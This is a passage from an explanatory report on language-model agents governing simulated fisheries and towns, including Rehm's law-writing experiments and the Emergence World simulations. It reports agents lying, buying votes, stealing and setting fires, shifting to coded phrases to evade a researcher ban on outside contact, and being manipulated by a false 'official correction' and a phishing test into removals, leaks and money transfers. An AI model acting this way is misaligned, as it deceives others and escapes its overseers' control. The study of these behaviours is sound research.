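In each round, Rehm's agents fish, discuss what happened, and may each propose one binding law, written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, penalise anyone who exceeds the limit, move resources between members' savings and a common treasury, or remove a member from the group.

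The software first runs each draft on a copy of the current state. If the draft breaks a basic rule, for example by creating resources out of nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. The agents then vote based on a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of what changed in the test run, without seeing the code. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

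These agents have far more choice than the members of Pitt and colleagues' institutions, who could only switch between rules on a list. They wrote progressive taxes and welfare payments as well as catch limits. But they can change only what Rehm's software exposes, which excludes the majority rule. In Ostrom's terms, the agents write the operational rules, while the experimenter fixes the procedure for choosing those rules.

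Every agent needs the same amount of fish and can see what the others caught, so none has private information like Ruth's fuel costs. But they don't know the future. The instructions for writing laws give the lake's capacity as 100 even in versions where it falls, so the agents have to notice the decline for themselves. A test run shows only what a law would do in the present state of the lake.

### How many agents the lake can feed

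Let S_t be the stock of fish before round t, r_it the catch of agent i, and C_t the most fish the lake can hold. The next stock is

S_(t+1) = min(C_(t+1), 2·max(0, S_t − Σr_it)).

After the catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round. An agent that catches less uses its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

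When a lake with a capacity of 100 is full, the group can take 50, because the remaining 50 will double back to 100. Five agents need only 35, or 7 each. When the capacity is 56, the group can take 28 from a full lake, which is exactly enough for four agents. If five agents take 35 instead, the remaining 21 become 42. If they take 35 again, the remaining 7 become 14, which is not enough for the next round.

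Rehm ran three versions of the game, each lasting up to 12 rounds and starting with 100 fish.

| Supply | Capacity of the lake | Catch the lake can sustain | Five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Tight | Falls to 65 | 32.5 by the end | 35 |
| Too scarce | Falls to 56 | 28 by the end | 35 |

Under tight supply, agents who plan ahead can catch just enough extra in the early rounds to cover the later shortage. Under scarcity, the group has to draw on resources stored outside the lake, reduce its numbers, or let somebody starve.

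The main measure of success is the share of runs that reached the end of round 12 without anyone starving. Rehm calls this "intact-community survival", but members removed by law do not count against it. One group counted as a success after expelling four of its five members and feeding the fifth.

### Survival with and without laws

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs of each, for a total of 40 runs per condition. Groups without laws played the same game and could still talk. The last two columns of the table, calculated from Rehm's averages, show how many of the 200 agents were still in the game after round 12.

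| Supply | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws | Agents left, without laws | Agents left, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% | 125 | 159 |
| Tight | 5.0% | 5.0% | 21 | 25 |
| Too scarce | 0.0% | 2.5% | 18 | 18 |

Under abundance, laws turned 12 failures into successes and three successes into failures. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six comparisons between groups with and without laws, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. Correcting for this raises p to .211, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

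The effect of the laws also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs without laws to four with them, which accounts for nearly half of the overall gain. Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one. Mistral Large 3 had none with or without laws. Without laws, its agents never overfished, but some starved in every run because they caught too little from a healthy lake.

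Under scarcity, giving agents the power to make laws did not change how many of them stayed in the game. A well-run group could have kept four of its five members, which would have been 160 agents across the 40 runs.

### Reasoning, a single lawmaker and a treasury

Rehm then tried three changes to the scarce version. In one, the models used extended reasoning, working through a problem at length before answering. In another, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. In the last, the treasury started with 100 units.

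| Version | No starvation | Agents left, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, as before | 2.5% | 18 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 33 |
| One agent enacts laws alone | 15.0% | 19 |
| Treasury of 100 units | 27.5% | 56 |

Groups succeeded at the same rate with extended reasoning as with the treasury. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, whereas 10 of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five.

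A treasury of 100 was enough to solve the problem. Together, five agents need 7 units a round more than the lake can provide at its smallest capacity, or 84 over 12 rounds. However, the agents had to pass a law to pay the money out, and all 11 successes came from three of the eight models.

The single lawmaker did not do significantly better than a majority vote (p = .062). Across the 40 runs, it enacted all 32 of the removal laws it proposed, but 19 of them removed nobody at the time, and the software did not allow the lawmaker itself to be removed. It also enacted only 3.3 laws per run, against 10.6 in groups with extended reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of having fewer laws.

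### Removals that lost the vote

Rehm traces the failures under scarcity mainly to voting. Across all three supply levels in the basic version of the game, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531.

| Type of law | Proposals | Share of all proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit catches | 1,012 | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Redistribute resources | 641 | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Remove a member named in the test run | 366 | 16.9% | 1.6% |
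| Remove members later, none named | 98 | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Other | 54 | 2.5% | 18.5% |

The agents could think of removing someone, but they passed only six of the 366 proposals that named a member. Some refusals were sensible. The agents made 91 of the proposals when fish were abundant and removing anyone would have been pointless. Of the 118 they made under scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two members, although a full lake could feed four (an overfished one may feed fewer). The low pass rate therefore partly reflects bad drafting, and Rehm's data do not show how many groups would have survived if they had passed more of these laws.

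Agents often turned against their own proposals. Nearly all the removal laws described a type of member, such as the newest, without naming anyone. The test run then showed whom the law would remove. In the scarce games without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own law 66% of the time when it would remove others and 19% of the time when it would remove them. A rule that looks acceptable beforehand can lose support once people know how it affects them, as in the theory of voting with private information.

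Only one group in the basic version survived scarcity without starvation. In round 5, an agent called Luke proposed reducing the group to the number the lake could support. The test run removed four of the five members, including Luke, and the law passed by three votes to two. All three votes in favour came from members it removed, so the member it spared must have voted against it.

Comments in the code described a fair lottery, but the program favoured whoever had been in the game for the shortest time. All five members had been there from the start, so their order on a list decided who stayed. The program also removed more members than its author may have intended. When the stock was below 28, it subtracted 14 from the stock, divided by 7 and rounded down. The result was always less than 2, so the law left only one member whenever it applied.

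Removing a member early may work better than removing one late. All seven groups that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 reached the end without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. This evidence is observational and covers very few groups, and those that acted early may already have been doing better.

### The same removal, now or later

Some laws remove members only if conditions get worse. If those conditions don't hold during the test run, the ballot names nobody. In the scarce games with voting, including the variants with extended reasoning and a treasury, agents passed 34% of these deferred removals and 6% of those that named someone. But the laws differed in other ways too, so Rehm ran a controlled test with a law that one group had passed. In outline, it says:

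- If the stock is at or below a threshold, limit each member's catch to what they need to survive.
- Then remove any member whose last catch plus savings comes to less than 7.

On every ballot, one member had caught 5 fish and the others 7, so the law would select that member. Rehm changed the threshold. If it was above the current stock, the removal happened in the test run and the ballot named the member. If it was 10, well below the current stock, the test run changed nothing. For comparison, a harmless version raised the selected member's catch limit instead of removing them. The eight models cast 2,382 usable votes, including some on a version described below, and approved the law at these rates:

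| What happens to the selected member | At once, member named | Only if the stock falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 8.3% | 54.7% |
| Higher catch limit | 60.1% | 63.0% |

A law that removed a member had an approval rate about 52 percentage points lower than one that helped them when the law took effect immediately, but only 8 points lower when it was deferred. Seven of the eight models approved deferred removal more often than immediate removal. GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly all of both.

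Deferral delayed the removal and also took the name off the ballot. A follow-up test separated these two changes. In one version, the ballot stated that the law would remove one agent immediately but did not name it. In another, the ballot named the agent that a deferred law would remove.

| Ballot | Approval when the law removes the voter | Approval when it removes someone else |
|---|---|---|
| At once, named | 3.8% | 14.8% |
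| At once, not named | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Deferred, named | 15.3% | 50.6% |
| Deferred, not named | 53.8% | 56.1% |

Delaying a removal affected votes more than leaving the member's name off the ballot. Overall, the name mattered mainly when it was the voter's own, but individual models differed. Mistral Small 4, for instance, was more willing to approve a deferred removal when the ballot named another member.

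### What the voters knew

The summary stated that the deferred law could remove someone, and two-thirds of the voters mentioned removal when they explained their votes, so they had not simply missed it. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, 80% mentioned removal, and approval of the deferred removal fell from 74% to 35%. Approval of the immediate removal also fell, from 12% to 4%, and the voters became warier of the harmless version too, which suggests that code makes them more cautious in general.

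The voters seem to have known less about how the law would affect them. The ballot listed everyone's last catch, so a careful voter with a catch of 5 could have seen the risk of being removed. Yet voters approved their own deferred removal about as often as someone else's, unless the ballot named them.

There are good reasons to prefer the deferred law. It removes nobody unless the stock falls to 10, and by then a different member might be short of fish. In the live games, removals followed 28 of the 31 removal laws that had named someone in their test runs, but only 24 of the 66 that had named nobody.

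The deferred law would also come too late to save anyone without savings. If only one agent remained on a lake with 10 fish, it would take 7, and the other 3 would double to 6, too few for the next round. So the version that voters found easiest to accept was nearly useless against starvation. Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. The replay supports the narrower claim that voters who know a law can remove people are much more willing to pass it if the removal is conditional and nobody's name appears.

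Testing a law under current conditions can also be misleading. One group using extended reasoning passed a law unanimously after the test run listed all five members as active. The law recalculated each round who could stay, and two rounds later it removed four of them. In another group, agents passed a law to top up the savings of poor members but forgot to take the money from the treasury. The draft passed its test because nobody was poor at the time. The software cancelled every payment the law later triggered because it created resources from nothing.

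Because the laws are programs, the software could also test them on a poorer lake before the vote. In the follow-up test, warnings that named the member a deferred law would remove reduced approval from 55% to 33%, so better information could make useful removals harder to pass as well as harmful ones.

### Changing votes with one added note

In another controlled test, Rehm used a simpler, fixed law that immediately removed one named agent, and the ballot made this clear. Rehm varied the supply of fish, whether that agent was the voter or somebody else, and a short note at the start of the instructions. The models cast 5,760 votes, half of them with extended reasoning. The table gives some of the results.

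| Note added to the instructions | Approved removing someone else | Approved their own removal | Approved their own removal under scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Members should put the community first | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Members should put their own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The removed member will not survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires a proven offence and a prior warning | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

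Under scarcity, approval of the voter's own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91.2%, depending on the note. The note about community also endorsed removals and promised that the group's survival would reward sacrifice, so its effect does not come from an appeal to duty alone. Approval of removing others fell more when a fair procedure was required than when agents were told that the removed member would die. The agents reported a moral cost on more than 90% of ballots under every note, but the ballot included a direct question about this.

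Extended reasoning made voters more willing to accept removal when removal could help. Among the five models for which Rehm could pair votes, it changed 106 votes under scarcity from no to yes and 24 from yes to no, out of 600 pairs. Under abundance, it slightly reduced approval. The increase under scarcity fits the live games, where groups with extended reasoning passed more removals.

False information can have an even larger effect. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to remove a member from an abundant lake. The most effective message, presented as an official correction, falsely stated that fish were scarce and that the member had agreed to leave and would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40. A group whose members depend on someone else's description of the game is therefore vulnerable to being misled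 by whoever writes it.

### How much depends on the set-up

The two voting tests gave quite different results for similar choices. With no added note, voters approved the immediate removal of another named member half the time in the last test and about 14% of the time in the replay. The tests used different laws, and only the last included votes with extended reasoning. Each test used one basic law, so Rehm cannot say how the rates would vary across a wider range of laws.

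Small details can greatly affect the results of such simulations. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same character description laid out in different ways, for example as prose or as a table. Changing only the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only the rules of interaction can alter the results about as much as switching to a different family of models.

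Rehm's use of eight models partly protects against this problem, but all the live games used the same basic design for the agents' instructions and memory. A secret ballot or a two-thirds majority might lead to different laws. Each group also consisted of five copies of the same model with identical needs. Ruth, Tomas and Ines, by contrast, would have to write their laws without knowing whether a member who claimed to need more fish was telling the truth.

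## Simulated societies of language-model agents

Rehm's agents could do little except fish, talk and pass laws. In other simulations from 2026, language-model agents spent two weeks in a virtual town where they could also write blogs, steal from each other, set fire to buildings and amend a constitution. Agents behave in more varied ways in such an open setting, but the causes of their behaviour are harder to identify.

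### Five copies of one town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe five copies of a town that their company, Emergence AI, ran for 15 days. In four towns, a single model ran all ten residents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth town mixed the four models. Every town had the same ten roles, such as "risk researcher" and "conflict mediator", and the agents had more than 120 tools.

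An agent's energy runs down constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. To recharge, it must go home and spend credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more if the others vote to reward its recent work. Its instructions list where the other agents are and roughly how many credits they hold, but each agent's exact balance and energy level are private.

Every town started with a constitution of five articles, which the agents could amend. A proposal passed if at least 70% of all agents voted for it. The proposer's vote counted automatically, so a proposal in a town of ten needed six more votes. Other articles required agents to vote and tied their standing to contributions that others could verify. Two articles conflicted, since one made silence a violation of civic duty and the other permitted it.

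The agents' instructions and tool descriptions warned that violence, theft and arson were crimes. The tools for committing them still worked, because the researchers wanted to see which agents would use them. But the instructions also encouraged violence by listing punching among the ways to raise an agent's "influence", one of its four needs, and the conflict mediator's role description recommended physical confrontations.

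The agents drafted and approved their own laws, but a separate language model, which they could not see, put them into effect. This model, the Town Hall Administrator, checked drafts for clarity and duplication. When a proposal passed, the Administrator amended the constitution, added a tool, or created or removed an agent.

### What the towns enacted

The table combines figures from Akkil and colleagues with crime totals from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a blog post by the company Emergence AI. The last column shows how many lies the researchers confirmed against the simulation's records.

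| Model | Agents alive at the end | Articles added | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 32 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 12 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | 352 or 237 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The blog post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

The Grok agents all died within four days. Agents in this simulation die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so punches do not kill. But a thief can take up to ten credits at once, which may leave the victim unable to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected to keep themselves alive, and all died within seven days. They drafted proposals but never voted on one.

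The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a requirement that public claims be testable, and a system of reputation scores. Over the whole run, they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI describes this as a rubber stamp, but the voting rule may have made the consensus look stronger than it was. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, and a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer supported it, so up to three agents could have opposed a law but not voted before it passed.

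The agents' instructions also strongly influenced some of these laws. Flora, the agent that proposed the inactivity tax, had a role description with instructions to push for taxes and make inactivity expensive. The rule about testable claims resembles a starting article that required proof of any discovery. But the instructions cannot fully explain the laws, because the Grok agents had the same instructions and added no articles.

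### Which laws the agents obeyed

The crime totals count breaches of the prohibitions the designers supplied. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents obeyed the articles they added, so nobody knows whether the Claude town's 32 new articles changed anyone's behaviour.

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In a typical lie, an agent with credits left told several others that it had none and was about to shut down. The count is inflated, because a lie told to five agents counts as five. The paper is unclear about whether lying was against the rules. It lists deception among the prohibitions but elsewhere classes it as breaking no explicit rule, and the articles and warnings reproduced in the paper do not mention deception.

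The total of 18 excludes 11 statements from two declared experiments, in which Claude agents spread false claims to see how the others would react. The town's articles on testable claims were presumably meant to make public claims more reliable, but they rewarded this kind of experiment and so encouraged agents to publish false ones.

Agents in several towns also tried to buy votes. The Grok agents made about 25 such offers in their short lives. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two completed deals. In one, two agents traded votes, and in the other, the recipient returned the payment.

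In the mixed town, the agents approved a proposal to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival and published a welcome letter. The researchers' audit later listed a reference to Lux as misinformation, although an agent could reasonably have believed the town hall's record.

Emergence AI also reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. This one vote shows only that an agent can do this. Rehm's voters rarely did so without a note urging them to put the community first.

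### What a single run can show

Emergence AI ran each version of the town several times and reported one representative run of each. Akkil and colleagues say the overall pattern was consistent but the numbers varied, and they do not give a range. They present the results as illustrations and make no statistical claims about which model is best. One run can show that something is possible, such as a group of agents lying to each other while committing no crimes, but not how often it happens.

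The paper's main example of agents picking up bad habits from their neighbours is Kade, an agent running on Claude. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. All three were against Flora, which ran on Gemini there and had burned Kade's home twice. But even at the mixed-town rate, Kade would have had about a one in four chance of committing no violations in the Claude town. The other nine Claude agents also had clean records, which makes it more plausible that the neighbours had an effect. Even so, one agent's retaliation against an arsonist is weak evidence that it had adopted a new norm.

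The table can't establish that the Claude agents behaved well because they had passed so many laws, since the same model wrote the laws and decided whether to obey them. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed only three violations in 8,168 actions without the Claude town's laws, which suggests that those laws were not the main reason for the Claude town's low crime rate. Gemini's town added 12 articles and had the most crime.

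The Grok agents' behaviour is harder to explain. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. The mixed town had different neighbours and different laws, and Grok agents held only three of its ten roles. Any of these could explain the lower rate.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the laws by giving the Claude town's constitution to Grok agents, preventing a group of Claude agents from adding any articles to their constitution, and repeating each version many times. The models would also need to be more comparable, since the Grok agents used a version of Grok without reasoning.

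### Emergence World 2

In September 2026, Emergence AI published a larger experiment, which ran eight worlds of ten agents each for 16 days (Fernández de Lis, *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, 2026). Seven worlds each used one model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth used a mixture. The agents could again vote and amend a constitution. The company added a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language*, 2026).

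The Grok world again ended on the fourth day. The Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация* says that its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate.

*Gli agenti IA si inventano un linguaggio e un gergo tutto loro* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, reports, citing El País, that agents in a simulated world of Claude agents found that contact with people outside the simulation would help their economy grow. The researchers had forbidden such contact. When the system enforced the ban, the agents reportedly stopped using the word "contact" and pursued the same goal in coded phrases.

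Rules are also harder to enforce when outsiders can't follow what agents say. Fernández de Lis reports that the share of messages the researchers could not understand approached 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, and exceeded 40% in the Claude world. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, based on the full report, gives 40%, 35% and 30% respectively. It adds that other language models, not people, judged the messages, and that the researchers do not treat shared jargon alone as evidence of concealment.

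Some of the jargon served as norms. In the mixed world, a "cold read" was an independent check that agents used to settle disputes. In the Mistral world, agents warned each other nearly 5,000 times that the "ledger remembers who", meaning that their past actions would count against them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that nobody had instructed the agents to invent such expressions or rewarded them for it. But SmarterArticles notes that agents whose reputations are at stake have more reason to develop words for trust, so the designers' reputation system may have contributed to the jargon.

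The researchers also staged emergencies. 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів* reports that malicious instructions in a phishing test led a group of ten agents to leak information, transfer money and recruit others, and that the test ended with the central bank on fire. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents in another scenario accepted false information from each other without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group. Requiring a large majority gives little protection when most of the voters believe the same false claim.

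The second experiment changed the models, the economy and the events at once, so comparing it with the first cannot show which change mattered. Outsiders also could not check much of it. In late September, SmarterArticles found that the constitution and settings were public but the full transcripts were not.

### What a law does in other simulations

In NomicLaw, language-model agents propose laws and vote on them, but nothing carries the laws out. Democracy-in-Silico has elections, but its software does not execute any consequences of them either. Such experiments can show which proposals agents will support, but not whether they would obey a law when doing so left them worse off. In Law in Silico, specialised legislators make the laws, so the agents who live under a law do not write it.

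The advice of elected leaders mattered in Faulkner and colleagues' fishery, although it was not binding. In contrast, software enforced every law in Rehm's fishery, and smart contracts would do the same in AgentCity. Laws in Emergence World fall in between, because the administrator can change the constitution or remove an agent, but many articles depend on the residents to follow them.

TerraLingua is closer to this report's setting, because its agents see only nearby events and can leave written rules for later generations. Among Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's apple-pickers, the duty to clean the river died out because newcomers could learn it only by watching someone do it. Writing could solve this problem, since a written duty can outlast everyone who performs it, as long as a newcomer finds the text and believes it.

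### The same agents under different rules

Emergence World gave every town the same starting rules and changed the model. *Artificial Institutions* (August 2026) varied both, in a much smaller setting. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once per period. The best result is three trades, with gains of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Each agent knows only its own value or cost and the public history of earlier periods.

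The experiment compared five rules of exchange:

- **Call market:** everyone submits a sealed price, and software matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- **Posted offers:** sellers name prices and buyers choose among them.
- **Posted bids:** buyers name prices and sellers choose.
- **Continuous double auction:** agents arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or make their own.
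- **Bargaining:** agents meet in random pairs and trade if the buyer's one bid is at least as high as the seller's one asking price.

Each of four models played ten markets of five periods under each rule. The table shows the percentage of possible gains they achieved.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
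| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The rules' averages range from 56% to 89%, and the models' from 57% to 81%. The choice of rule accounts for about 32% of the variance among the 20 individual figures, and the choice of model for 22%. The remaining 46% depends on the combination of rule and model, though some of that is chance. Gemini, for example, did best of all the models in the call market and in bargaining, but worst in the continuous double auction.

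Part of a rule's effect does not depend on how agents behave. If every agent had named its true value or cost, the call market would have achieved all the gains from trade. Random pairing would have achieved 84% on average, because it sometimes matches a high-value buyer with a high-cost seller. Bargaining agents achieved 56%, so most of their loss came from how they behaved under the rule.

The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers proposed the prices, and 14% when buyers proposed them. The proposing side got the smaller share, apparently because it made its offers attractive enough for the other side to accept.

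The agents did not choose any of these rules, and a market with eight traders and five periods is far simpler than a town. But if Gemini can be the best model under one rule and the worst under another, the ranking of the towns in Emergence World may also depend on their starting rules. For instance, the Gemini agents might have committed fewer crimes if punching had not raised their influence.

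## Whether rules should come from one designer or from the agents

Suppose the district council offers to write the lake's rules. It employs scientists and lawyers, and it could issue a fishing limit by Monday. Ruth, Tomas and Ines might turn it down for four separate reasons. The council lacks their knowledge. A council that writes every rule has a lot of power. People should have a say in rules that bind them. And three fishers who meet every week can correct a bad rule sooner than a council can.

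### Knowledge that never reaches the council

The argument from knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who attacked central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If one mind had all the relevant facts, he wrote, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. But the facts are scattered among many people, and many concern passing circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. A planner cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

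That man also has to know something about everyone else. Hayek's solution was prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce. No price rises when young fish die in the lake, so its users have to pass on such news by talking, voting or making rules.

The best-known reply came from Oskar Lange. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts his proposal that a planning board set prices by trial and error, revising them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. A council could treat the fishing limit the same way, tightening it when the stock fell, without learning Ruth's costs. But the council would still not know which way of tightening the limit would hurt her least.

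Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of mechanism design, took up Hayek's challenge mathematically. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) calls a process informationally decentralised if each participant initially knows only about itself, so participants must exchange messages. When people harm each other, for example by polluting, it may be impossible to guarantee an efficient result with any fixed number of figures from each person, even if everyone is honest. This is as much a problem for a council that must first ask people about their costs as it is for a group that governs itself.

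Hayek's argument also supports local decisions more directly than local rule-making. Each Valencian farmer decides how much water his field needs, but a distant government could have written the rule that lets him do so. The argument favours local rule-making only where writing the rule itself takes local knowledge, as it did at Alanya, where the fishing sites had to be listed.

AI may weaken the argument for leaving rules to the agents because of their local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect powerful AI to turn unwritten local knowledge into records that a head office can use, and to help the office process more of them. They predict larger firms and less autonomy for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. But the same tools might also give local managers knowledge that only head office used to have.

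*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why a supervising AI agent knows less than the agents it supervises. Each agent has read material that the supervisor has not, and can hold only a limited amount of text at once. The supervisor cannot tell from another model's parameters how that model will behave. And it usually receives an explanation written after the decision instead of the reasoning that led to it.

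### A governor that restricts choices

A central rule-maker that leaves some choices to the agents can benefit from knowledge they have and it lacks. Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues tested this in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), using a game in which agents sit in a circle and each plays a card at every step. Each agent sees only its two neighbours and earns a reward when its card matches both of theirs. A central program, the governor, sees every card and earns a reward only when all the cards match. Before each step, it tells each agent which cards it may play, and the agents cannot disobey. Both the governor and the agents learn by trial and error.

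The researchers compared this with agents that had no governor and with a version they called full control.

| Agents | Cards | No governor | Full control | Governor and self-interested agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Good | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| 10 | 5 | Some success | Good | Good |
| 15 | 7 | None | About half as good as with a governor | Best of the three |
| 20 | 10 | None | None | Some success in 4 of 10 runs |

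In the successful runs with 20 agents, all the cards matched in more than 15% of steps, and the governor forbade about half of the cards. It left the agents some freedom because this earned more reward than dictating every move, although nobody had told it to do so.

The experiment is weaker evidence about central control than it seems. Under "full control", the governor could still leave several cards open, and with 15 agents it did. The main difference was the reward, which agents under full control earned only when every card matched. If 20 agents chose among ten cards at random, that would happen about once in 10^19 steps, so they had almost nothing to learn from. A central program rewarded for partial agreement might have done much better, since it could already see every card. The agents' goals were also close to the governor's. Oesterle and colleagues left conflicting goals, which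 are usual among fishers, to later work.

### One rule-maker's mistakes and power

Suppose that anyone who writes fishing rules has a 10% chance of ruining a lake. If the fishers at each of ten lakes write their own rules independently, one lake collapses on average. If one council writes a single rule for all ten, the average is the same, but the chance of losing every lake is 10%, rather than one in ten billion.

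This depends on the ten groups making their mistakes independently, which they might not do if they all consulted the same language model. Copies of one model can also coordinate poorly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between services. With two of the models tested, groups did markedly worse when all nine agents received the same random number than when each received a different one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall.

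A sole rule-maker may also serve its own interests, especially if it can expel others and nobody can expel it, as with Rehm's single lawmaker. Power may accumulate without anyone planning it. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), which is about organisations that members run by voting on a blockchain, argues that human institutions naturally drift towards centralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

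The usual remedy is to have somebody watch the rule-maker, but then somebody has to watch the watcher. Hurwicz suggests having guards watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. This works as long as the three do not agree to split the treasure. Hurwicz also notes that voters can remove a corrupt supervisor, which gives the next one a reason to behave. The farmers of Valencia have this power over their syndics. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a reason to make a central rule-maker removable, but only sometimes a reason to do without one.

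### A claim to be consulted

Even if the council always chose the best possible limit, it would be deciding for people who had not agreed to it. This objection is about legitimacy, so it is separate from the finding that laboratory groups often cooperate more under a rule they have chosen.

The argument for consulting agents about their rules is harder to apply to software. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) holds that artificial agents have no values of their own, only objectives that people designed. On this view, the people whom the agents serve or affect have the claim to be consulted. If ten agents vote to amend the constitution of a simulated town, their votes add nothing to its legitimacy unless each agent represents somebody.

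### Trying rules and correcting them

Local rule-making also lets groups try many rules at once. A council that tries one new rule everywhere may have a 30% chance of finding one that works. If ten lakes each try a different rule with the same chance, there is a 97% chance that at least one works, and the other lakes can copy it. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and a group that can amend its own rule can respond without waiting for the council's next meeting.

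But a council could run the same trial by assigning different rules to different lakes, and could compare the results more easily, so the argument mostly supports trying a variety of rules. Experiments also work best when people can undo their mistakes. The fishers of Alanya could spend ten years improving their rotation because a bad arrangement led only to quarrels and tangled nets. If the fish in a lake die out, people may not be able to try again.

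### When nobody is responsible

The council could answer that it decides quickly, keeps rules consistent between neighbouring lakes, can be held to account, and looks after people who don't fish. The three users may underestimate how much consistency matters. If two lakes close in different months, boats can move to whichever is open, so neither closure reduces fishing as much as intended.

The most direct recent evidence is for the need for someone to take responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks either to one Claude agent or to a team with a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost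 of no more than $1,000.

No one could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within a $1,000 budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The budget would pay for treating only 14. The experiment tested which goal would be given up, with the single agent's choice as the standard.

Teams usually sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was about 1 point lower. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a model's gap on one task does not predict its gap on another.

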